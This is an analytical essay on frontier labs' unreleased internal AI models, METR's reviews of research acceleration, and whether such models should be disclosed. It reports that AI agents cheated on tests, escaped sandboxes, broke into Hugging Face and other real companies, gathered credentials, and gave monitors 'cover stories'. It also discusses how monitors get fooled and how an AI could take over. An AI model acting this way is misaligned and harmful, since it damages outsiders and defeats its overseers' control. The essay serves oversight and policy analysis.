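The system card and the policy also differ on how much of the acceleration AI has to cause. If the pace of research is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. In the system card, Anthropic denied that internal use of the model accelerates its research by a factor of two, which is a claim about AI's effect. The policy's conditions, as Cotra gives them, are that total progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. A company could therefore meet those conditions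 even if AI's own effect were smaller than a factor of two.

The word "expect" then made much of this argument unnecessary. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, one day after the date of the Mythos 5.2 card, it filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both documents can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

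They are consistent, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important half of the answer. A threshold that includes expected progress can't depend only on the model a company is releasing. Anthropic was using a stronger model by then, and the early version of Model 3 had also been better at AI research than the released version.

### What the reviews show about Anthropic's judgement

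Anthropic's measurements held up fairly well. METR used many of them, and the two organisations' estimates of the same quantities were close. Anthropic's interpretation of its evidence was weaker. In February, it drew a conclusion that its survey and argument did not adequately support. In August, it said publicly that it was below a factor of two, but admitted only in the private version that it might be above. Both errors were more reassuring than the evidence justified. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to read the company's qualitative ratings alongside the underlying numbers.

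The November determination also raises a question about the August one. The policy that took effect on 8 July already covered both expected and observed progress. By the August report, Anthropic thought it plausible that it had passed a factor of two, and it was training stronger models. It may have had good reasons to expect less progress in August than in November, since Models 3 and 4 were not yet finished. But METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July is easier to believe now that the company has declared the threshold met without waiting for evidence from another model.

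METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date of the August report. It concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, which is useful evidence about those models. But METR could have found a high risk, and staff would then already have been exposed to it for almost four months. Anthropic also finished training two more models during that period, and was already relying on the next generation when the review came out. Some delay is unavoidable when a small team spends eleven weeks on difficult data. The same delay matters more as progress speeds up, because more new models will have been trained by the time the report appears.

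Anthropic has announced a partial remedy. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the company committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic will adopt the evaluators on its own but does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from this commitment and began well before it. He also promised that Anthropic would report on its pace of progress and its position under the policy.

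Embedded evaluators could examine a model before most staff start using it, which METR could not do for the models it reviewed in November. Whether they reduce the risk will depend on how early they see each model and whether Anthropic has to wait for their answer. They would also need better publication terms than METR had, or the public would still have to take their conclusions largely on trust.

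## Whether keeping a model internal makes it safer

Embedded evaluators matter partly because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers but does much less about other dangers. In the summer of 2026, unreleased models harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them.

The answer also depends on what the company would otherwise do. Withholding a model from customers removes some dangers and adds few if the company would use it internally anyway. But internal use adds dangers if the company would otherwise leave the model unused or never train it.

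### The argument for withholding

The argument that keeping a model internal makes it safer starts from the premise that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. These outsiders include criminals who would use the model to break into computers and people who would ask it for help with a weapon. Anthropic acted on this premise in April 2026, when it said it would not publicly release Mythos because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. A general release would have let attackers as well as other users use the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

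The protection from keeping a model internal lasts only until someone else offers a comparable model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many external models, including open-source ones, will soon match the company's own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

The argument also assumes that a developer can monitor its own staff's use more closely than it could monitor millions of customers. Close monitoring would help against both harmful actions by the model and misuse by employees. The best example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session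 instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

One of the failures, however, had effects outside the company. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model escaped its sandbox and also posted them publicly, on the site of a contest for training small language models quickly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. The method was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back, and could not have taken back something dangerous either.

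Finally, delay gives a developer time to improve its security, monitoring and training, which could help against every danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows what a company can do in a few months. In early April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it paused most new product features. It also froze its production training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them.

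Anthropic admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and its models turned out to have attacked real companies during those evaluations. Delaying a release also doesn't delay internal use, so the dangers inside the company can begin before the safeguards are ready.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenged the focus on release in January 2025. METR accepted that tests before release suit products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens, by contrast, have to take strong precautions long before anyone uses the results, because a laboratory accident can harm the public. METR argued that powerful AI is more like the pathogen, and wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

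A model kept internal can still be stolen, and someone who steals its weights can run it without the developer's filters. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end customer misuse by withdrawing the model and end the risks of internal use by no longer using it, but thieves can take the weights as long as they exist.

METR acknowledges that secrecy offers some protection, because thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of. That protection is weak for a company widely known to have stronger models than it sells. Anthropic judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company says it must now also guard against its own models breaking out of its systems. It has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Measures like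 these reduce the risk of theft far more than withholding a model from customers does.

Keeping a model internal reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but those who still have access may have a more dangerous version. Stix and colleagues note that companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They left theft and insider misuse out of their main scenarios but gave examples of both. A rogue employee could, for instance, tamper with training so that later models stayed loyal to that employee.

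The incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the summer of 2026 describe no deliberate misuse by staff. This is only slightly reassuring, because the companies were investigating what models had done on their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR also warned in 2025 that models might pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. The most serious case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was running a difficult cybersecurity test on several models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, which it had never meant to release.

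| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which it had not allowed |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents get into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
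| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

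The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found them, so the attack gained them nothing.

Not selling a model does little to protect another company if the model can attack that company during a test. But the model's unreleased status did not cause the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset.

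Missing safeguards explain more of the breach. OpenAI ran the test without the protections that its customers' models have. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and the software around the model could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was monitoring many of its main training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

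In this case the product had more protection than the research model, which is strong evidence against assuming that a developer watches an internal model more closely. Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards, which is to measure what the underlying model can do, but they then depend on the test environment to contain it.

Monitoring also helps only if the right people act on the results. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how significant the messages seen in May were. OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

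OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the missed warning in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster.

### Anthropic's incidents

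Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives details of the three break-ins that the company had found in its own records:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
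- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. The company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

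Unlike OpenAI's models, each model in these attacks worked alone, and none had to break out of a sealed environment, because a partner's test systems were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access. It therefore initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic later took a harsher view, concluding that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also gave the internal research model less credit for stopping, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns that researchers started from earlier points in the session.

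As at OpenAI, customers' versions had protections that the tested models lacked. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks it disclosed in July. But even close monitoring can miss misconduct. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

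The incidents are evidence that a model can endanger outsiders even if they have no access to it. They do not mean that Anthropic or OpenAI should have released the models sooner, because developers usually run such tests before release and an earlier release would not have removed the need for them.

### Faster research and concentrated power

In their April 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues focused on two scenarios. In one, people lose control of AI because a company delegates its research to a model that secretly pursues its own goals. The model does useful work, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. The model can then weaken safety research, hide copies of itself or influence its successors. Each new model also speeds up development of the next, which leaves people less time to check them.

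In the primer's example, better methods normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If AI researchers raise that improvement from threefold to ninefold a year, the company gets a normal year's threefold improvement in six months, because the square root of nine is three. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, though in calendar time the pace only doubles.

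That doubling now looks much less hypothetical. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although METR measured test scores, not efficiency. There is less evidence for the secret goals. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model wanted anything beyond completing its task or tried to avoid oversight. OpenAI's agents were more worrying because some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They were still mostly trying to pass a test, and they often coordinated badly, but Stix and colleagues had warned that models might seek resources in this way.

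Withholding a model does not slow research. It may even speed it up, because the company can use the computing power it would otherwise need for customers to do research.

In the other scenario, a company or a few people inside it gain too much power. Stix and colleagues point out that progress through better software doesn't require new data centres, so outsiders may not notice it. A small group with sole access to a far stronger model could gain an advantage in persuasion, intelligence work and cyberattacks. At the extreme, it could attempt a coup with few human accomplices, because the AI would do work that normally requires many people's cooperation.

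This scenario remains speculative, and the 2026 incidents provide no evidence that anyone has attempted it. But withholding a model worsens this danger more directly than any other, because the advantage comes from exclusive access. Releasing the model would spread that ability more widely, but it would also lead to more misuse by customers.

Keeping a company's best model secret can also do milder harm, even without bad intentions, because the public can prepare only for the weaker models it knows about. METR argued that the public has a right to know about major new abilities so that it can prepare. For example, people are easier to deceive with fake photographs if they don't know that AI can make convincing ones of any scene.

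### The incentive not to release

When a developer releases a model, it runs its full set of tests, publishes a system card and has to respond when customers and researchers find faults. If release is the only reason to do these things, a developer that keeps a model internal avoids both the work and the scrutiny.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models and use them for the same research. One also sells its model and publishes the test results, while the other keeps its model internal and publishes nothing for months. Staff and the public face the same dangers from internal use at both companies, but outsiders can examine only the model that is sold.

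Companies have the strongest incentive to keep their most dangerous models internal, though these are the models that most need outside scrutiny. More dangerous models need more testing and stronger safeguards before release, so they cost more to sell, while using them internally may cost no more than using less dangerous ones.

Stix and colleagues identify further reasons to withhold a model. Safety work on a product does more to improve a company's reputation and attract customers than safety work on an internal model. Companies may also want to deny their best models to competitors, particularly if they expect most of the rewards to go to whoever builds human-level AI first. Long internal use is not new, as OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

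A company can neglect an internal model without trying to avoid scrutiny. Its testers work towards launch dates, so they can easily keep putting off a model that has none. Something like this probably happened with Model 2. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because OpenAI had planned to release it and then had to explain why it would not. If OpenAI had always meant to keep that model internal, outsiders might never have heard of it.

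Other factors reduce the incentive to keep a model internal. Developers earn most of their money by selling models, and few would give up the revenue from a good one just to avoid publishing a system card. Company frameworks also contain some requirements for internal models. The incentive therefore matters most when a company already doubts whether a release is worthwhile.

OpenAI's response to the July attack partly addresses the problem. It now requires monitoring of reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all tool-use evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule would cover Internal Model 1 because it depends on a model's capability, not on plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. OpenAI also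 kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's response still depended partly on release plans. Its two-week training pause applied to its latest models "intended for deployment", though the main attacker was a model it had never intended to release. It did isolate that model's weights and put its largest planned training run on hold. These steps all concern security and monitoring, and none of them obliges OpenAI to publish anything about an internal model.

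### The staff debate of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that people at both companies were arguing over whether to release their strongest models, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could do so safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

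More than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the two companies, told Axios about this debate. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, that controlling them in internal tests was difficult or even impossible, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a "cover story". Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. With this many sources, the worry is probably real and fairly common, but their number doesn't show how many employees hold each view. Outsiders also can't check the tests the sources described.

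Named sources support some of these claims. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face confirms that the company failed to contain a model during a test. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled a monitor makes the claim about cover stories more plausible, though it doesn't establish that the newer models deceive monitors deliberately. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead publicly quoted the company's chief executive: "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe."

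The claim that the unreleased models are "far more powerful" is harder to assess. Model 2's measured lead over Mythos 5 was small on the general index and larger on research problems, but the sources may have meant newer models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying the public deserves to hear directly from the employees. Testimony from named staff would help settle such questions.

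Keeping the strongest models internal is a poor remedy for the main problem the sources described. It would stop customers from misusing the models, but if a company struggles to control a model in its own tests, the danger exists before any customer has access.

Stopping training, as some people propose, would address this problem better. The agents at OpenAI first exchanged unauthorised messages during training, so a rule that covered only release or staff use would have applied too late. But a company that stopped training would give up the benefits of better models, including for safety research, and a competitor might continue. Stopping would also do nothing about the models the company already has.

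Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep the models internal and outsiders use them only through limited products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits and have fewer opportunities for misuse, but each company would still have to secure the full model and control how its own staff and agents used it. Business Today notes researchers' warning that internal testing and use would still carry risks.

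OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply addresses the danger from customers but not what happens to a model while its release is on hold. Anthropic addressed internal use directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

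Anthropic's answer matches what METR argued almost two years earlier. By that standard, Anthropic should have completed its full assessment of Model 2 before staff came to rely on it, whether or not it planned to sell the model.

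## Arguments for and against disclosing unreleased models

Outsiders can criticise Anthropic for relying on a lightly tested Model 2 only because the company told them about it. If Anthropic had said nothing, it would have run the same risks and avoided the criticism. People arguing for or against disclosure therefore have to consider what companies will choose to admit, as well as what the public would gain.

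The argument for disclosure has four premises:

- Internal models can affect people outside the company.
- Released models are a poor guide to internal ones.
- Outsiders can act on the information.
- The benefit exceeds the cost.

### What outsiders gain

The break-ins of summer 2026 support the claim that internal models can affect outsiders, because some of the models responsible were unreleased. But the break-ins happened during tests, so they are weaker evidence about models doing their developers' ordinary work. Even if internal models can affect outsiders, it doesn't follow that developers should tell the public about them. An inspector with access to a chemical plant, for example, may protect its neighbours better than a published report would.

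There is some evidence that people who see only released models misjudge the pace of progress. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice the old rate, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi also quotes, says companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but it means a company can get more out of the same model than the public can.

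Public information still had some value. thezvi changed his views only slightly after METR's study, because people inside the companies had already been warning loudly that progress was fast. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index also equalled only about a month of progress. Released models are probably a worse guide to internal models' AI research ability than to their general ability, since Model 2's lead on CoBench was larger.

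Outsiders have acted on information about new models before. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that security staff have been preparing for AI-assisted attacks since Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April 2026. The article also describes a dispute over the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when Anthropic, without telling users, limited help with building highly capable AI. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", and developers also complained. Anthropic quickly promised to tell users whenever a model refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model.

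In both cases people had something specific to respond to. It is much less clear what anyone could do after learning that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" for internal work. Legislators might find such facts more useful than customers would. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, partly so that policymakers could write better-targeted rules.

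Anthropic has similarly argued that published safety frameworks and system cards could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. But its proposed framework calls for a system card "at the time of deployment" of a new model. If deployment means release, legislators would learn nothing from it about a model like Model 2. Information also helps only if somebody with authority uses it, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

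### Existence, ability, use and missing tests

Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on what the company discloses.

| What the company discloses | What outsiders can do with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Ask about it, and stop treating the best product as the limit of the technology | Rivals learn that the company may be ahead |
| What it can do | Prepare defences and correct forecasts | Rivals and thieves learn what they could gain |
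| How the company uses it | Judge where its faults could spread | Rivals learn how the company organises its research |
| Which tests the company did not run | Put less weight on a reassuring rating | The company attracts criticism that silent rivals avoid |

An early proposal called for developers to disclose new capabilities. It was one of four transparency measures that Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI regulation bill on which they still disagreed. Their *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes that it has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by its own safety plan. The developer would disclose that it had reached the capability, but not how.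 It could announce this through the government's AI Safety Institute, which could leave out the company's name.

They also wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and safety cases for their models, including internal ones. A safety case is an argument that a model will behave as intended, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Developers could redact their safety cases and would not need a regulator's approval. The fourth measure was legal protection for whistleblowers.

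Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the public can't deliberate about AI if it doesn't know what companies are building, and that this ignorance might lead to uninformed laws, or to no response when one is needed. They also thought a company could build a world-changing system that only its staff and perhaps a few senior officials knew about. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* has since described a growing coalition for transparency that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

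The proposal might not have covered Model 2, however, since Anthropic described the model as a moderate improvement and did not say it had reached a major new capability. The proposal also relies on what developers observe, and a developer that skips a test may never observe the capability and so have nothing to announce. Requiring developers to say which tests they skipped would at least show which capabilities they might have missed.

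### Admitting that a test is missing

A reader told only that a model's risk is "low" will probably assume that the developer ran its usual tests. If the developer also says that it did not complete them, the reader can trust the rating less without concluding that the model is dangerous.

But admitting that a test was skipped can hurt a company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance that a model exceeds some capability threshold at 1.2% if it passed a sound test and 5% if nobody ran the test. Two companies skip the test and rate their models' risk as low. One admits skipping it, so the reader's estimate for its model is 5%. The other doesn't say whether it ran the test. If the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that it did and its model passed, the estimate for that model is about 2%. The first company's model looks more than twice as risky, although both companies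 skipped the test.

The penalty for candour shrinks if readers are more suspicious of silence. If they think there is only a 20% chance that the silent company's model passed a test, their estimate for that model rises to about 4.2%, and the other company's penalty falls below one percentage point.

Economists have described how suspicion of silence can push companies into disclosure. Companies with the best results publish them, so readers think worse of the rest. The next best then publish to set themselves apart, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This pressure works badly for unreleased models because readers can't be suspicious about a model they have never heard of.

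Responses to Anthropic's August report were mixed. thezvi wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of periodic Risk Reports. His view of Anthropic improved moderately, assuming the company had not left out the worst mistakes. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those reported, but not that Anthropic would choose to reveal them all.

Others gave less credit for openness. The OECD's monitor logged the Model 2 disclosure as an AI incident or hazard, whereas a company that had hidden a similar model would have no entry. The Next Web based its headline on a failure of biological-weapons filters that Anthropic itself had reported.

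Some of the criticism was deserved, since a company should not escape blame for a fault by admitting it. thezvi takes this view of later misalignment reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, calling them good things but thinking their contents reveal deep problems. But treating an admission as evidence that a company is worse than rivals that disclose nothing would be unfair.

If every developer had to list the tests it skipped, candid companies would be at less of a disadvantage. Developers would also have a reason to run the easier tests rather than report skipping them. But a company could shorten its list of standard tests so that it never skipped any, or run a token version of a demanding test. Readers could detect a shortened list by comparing it with the tests the company ran on its last released model. To detect a token test, they would need details of how the company ran each one.

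### Rivals, races and thieves

Anthropic's main objection to publishing more is that it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, the company said its redactions to METR's November study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff and thought the company had made the right call, though it was still assessing the pros and cons.

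The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish methods. If a technique doubles the pace of research at one company, a description of it could help every competitor. The risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model exists or wasn't given certain tests, because a competitor can't build a model from those facts. Ball and Kokotajlo's distinction between a capability and the method behind it partly answers this concern, but a rival that learns an ability is within reach may still invest in it with more confidence.

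Anthropic has let outsiders publish criticism of its safety arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR state that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. However, they worked only from Anthropic's report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than the team behind the November study.

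Fear of helping rivals also does not fully explain what Anthropic left out of its public report in August. According to KSL, METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In the private version, Anthropic had admitted that the acceleration might have passed a factor of two, but a competitor could not learn from that how to do the same. METR made the admission public in November, in a review that Anthropic had the right to redact. Publishing it in August would probably not have helped competitors much more.

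News of a stronger model might also make rivals hurry, even if they learn nothing else from it. The analyst Axios quoted on Model 2 was already discussing which company would reach human-level AI first. The best reply is that companies probably assume their rivals have unreleased models and may overestimate them. Accurate information could then reduce the pressure to hurry, especially if the lead is small. Companies that want to slow down together also need a way to know what the others have. But news of a large lead could frighten rivals into cutting corners, and there is little evidence about which effect would be greater.

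Disclosure could also show thieves where to find a model worth stealing. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse. Developers could likewise withhold details that would help a thief, such as where they store a model's weights or which activity they do not monitor.

Hiding a model's existence is a less dependable protection. Fortune (2026) reported on Mythos in March, after a data leak and before Anthropic announced the model. A leaked draft blog post called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A company that relies on this secrecy could lose its protection through a single leak. Secrecy makes more sense for a small developer that thieves have no other reason to target than it does for Anthropic or OpenAI.

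### The charge that warnings are marketing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about 40 selected companies and said that the model was too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "regulatory capture", which Entrepreneur explains as using safety warnings as a marketing strategy. (The phrase usually means bending regulation to one's own advantage.)

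Gary Marcus bases his argument in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* on the order of events. He writes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warnings, and that two months later the company "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale.

The warnings attracted attention. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes how the columnist Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about the model for millions of New York Times readers. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it promoted GPT-2's ability to write plausible text but withheld the model because it might produce disinformation and spam. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* recalls that episode and concludes that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt".

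A company's warning about an unreleased model can be true even if it is also good publicity. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, though not all of them accepted the most alarming claims. Marcus felt that "we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, but he accepted the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences needed work.

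Mythos 5's later break-in at a real security company supports the warning about what such models can do. The general release does not refute the warning, since the public version had filters that the tested model lacked. Neither event shows what the company's motives were. The leaked draft doesn't either, because companies write draft blog posts expecting the public to read them.

The charge that disclosure is marketing is most convincing when a company advertises an unreleased model's abilities but publishes nothing outsiders can check, because the company gets attention without scrutiny. More disclosure would help, particularly of test results, their uncertainty and the tests the company skipped, since these details are of little use as advertising.

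The charge applies less well to Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 than to the Mythos announcement, because the disclosure appeared in a 186-page report alongside worse risk ratings and an account of the company's own failures. But a company preparing to sell shares could still benefit if investors knew it had a better model than the ones it sells.

### Experimental models and numerous checkpoints

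Anthropic trains many exploratory models, and early claims about them may turn out to be wrong. Further training can remove a fault or an ability, and a score can make headlines despite wide error bars. Reporting on every checkpoint would also take up experts' time and make the important models harder to notice. Readers have limited patience as well, and thezvi found the August report hard to get through.

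Both objections are much weaker once a company relies on a model. By then, staff know enough to describe it roughly and say how uncertain they are, and few exploratory versions are likely to reach that stage. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, a developer would report when it first reached a major new capability, but would not have to report every later checkpoint that had it. Minor models, such as Anthropic's Model 1, need only a brief mention.

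A developer can correct an early claim that turns out to be wrong, though fewer people may notice the correction than saw the original claim. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing precise scores for an unfinished model, but a much weaker reason to hide that staff already depend on it.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether rivals speed up after a disclosure, whether thieves pay attention to it, and whether readers punish candid companies. Researchers could study some of these questions, for example by showing readers the same risk rating with and without a list of missing tests. The effect on rivals is harder to measure because companies rarely explain why they changed their plans.

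Even if everyone accepted the same facts, people would still disagree about whether they have a right to know about a risk they bear but can do nothing about. Ball and Kokotajlo appeal to "basic democratic rights" when they argue that people should know what goals and principles developers train powerful models to follow. Someone who values disclosure only for its results would first ask how people would use the information. People also differ over how much extra danger from faster competitors they would accept to prevent a few companies from developing powerful AI in secret.

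The two sides also disagree about who should decide what to disclose. Anthropic redacts commercially sensitive text from its risk reports when it thinks the public benefit does not justify revealing it, so the company is judging the public's interest in its own secrets. It asks reviewers who see the full text to comment on the redactions, but their comments can't overrule the company's decision.

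thezvi would have liked fewer redactions in METR's November study but accepted them as the price of getting it at all. He also supports a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If Congress kept the material confidential, legislators could examine the evidence without handing it to competitors, and Anthropic would no longer decide alone who gets to see it.

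## What a disclosure should contain, who should receive it and when

If Congress subpoenaed Anthropic, it would need to know what to ask for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes 15 questions that a developer should answer about the models it uses internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

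The questions apply to any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own AI research, development or core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use the model. Model 2 clearly meets this definition, while a model that only helped staff draft emails would not.

### The four categories

To describe an internal model's capabilities, a developer would explain how the model relates to its released ones, for instance whether it is a fine-tuned version of one, and broadly where their abilities differ. It would give scores on a few public benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of long software tasks. The developer would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models for its own use goes to internal models.

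Knowing how a model is related to others in its family helps outsiders infer what alignment training it had and which later models it may influence. The share of computing power it uses matters because a model can do more with more computing time per task. A rising share can also be a sign that the company is automating its research.

Competitors could learn from these answers too. Details of a model's family can reveal a new training run well before release, and a company that sees a rival moving computing power to internal work may shift its own. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer tell auditors and regulators about the model family first and the public after a short delay. The developer could publish a normalised figure for computing power, such as the change since its last report, and keep the hours of chip time private.

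The benchmarks are hard to run reliably, so a developer could run them only for major updates or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to saturating both benchmarks. If so, the developer should add a harder test, which could be one of its own, as Anthropic did with CoBench.

To describe how it uses the model, the developer would list the kinds of work it gives the model and how long the model usually runs without a person steering it. It would also report what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. These answers help outsiders estimate how far an undetected fault could spread. If staff and agents make 1,000 changes in a week, ten go unreviewed when experts review 99% of them, and 400 when experts review 60%. The developer would also describe how experts review changes, since an expert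 can read a change line by line or approve it after a glance.

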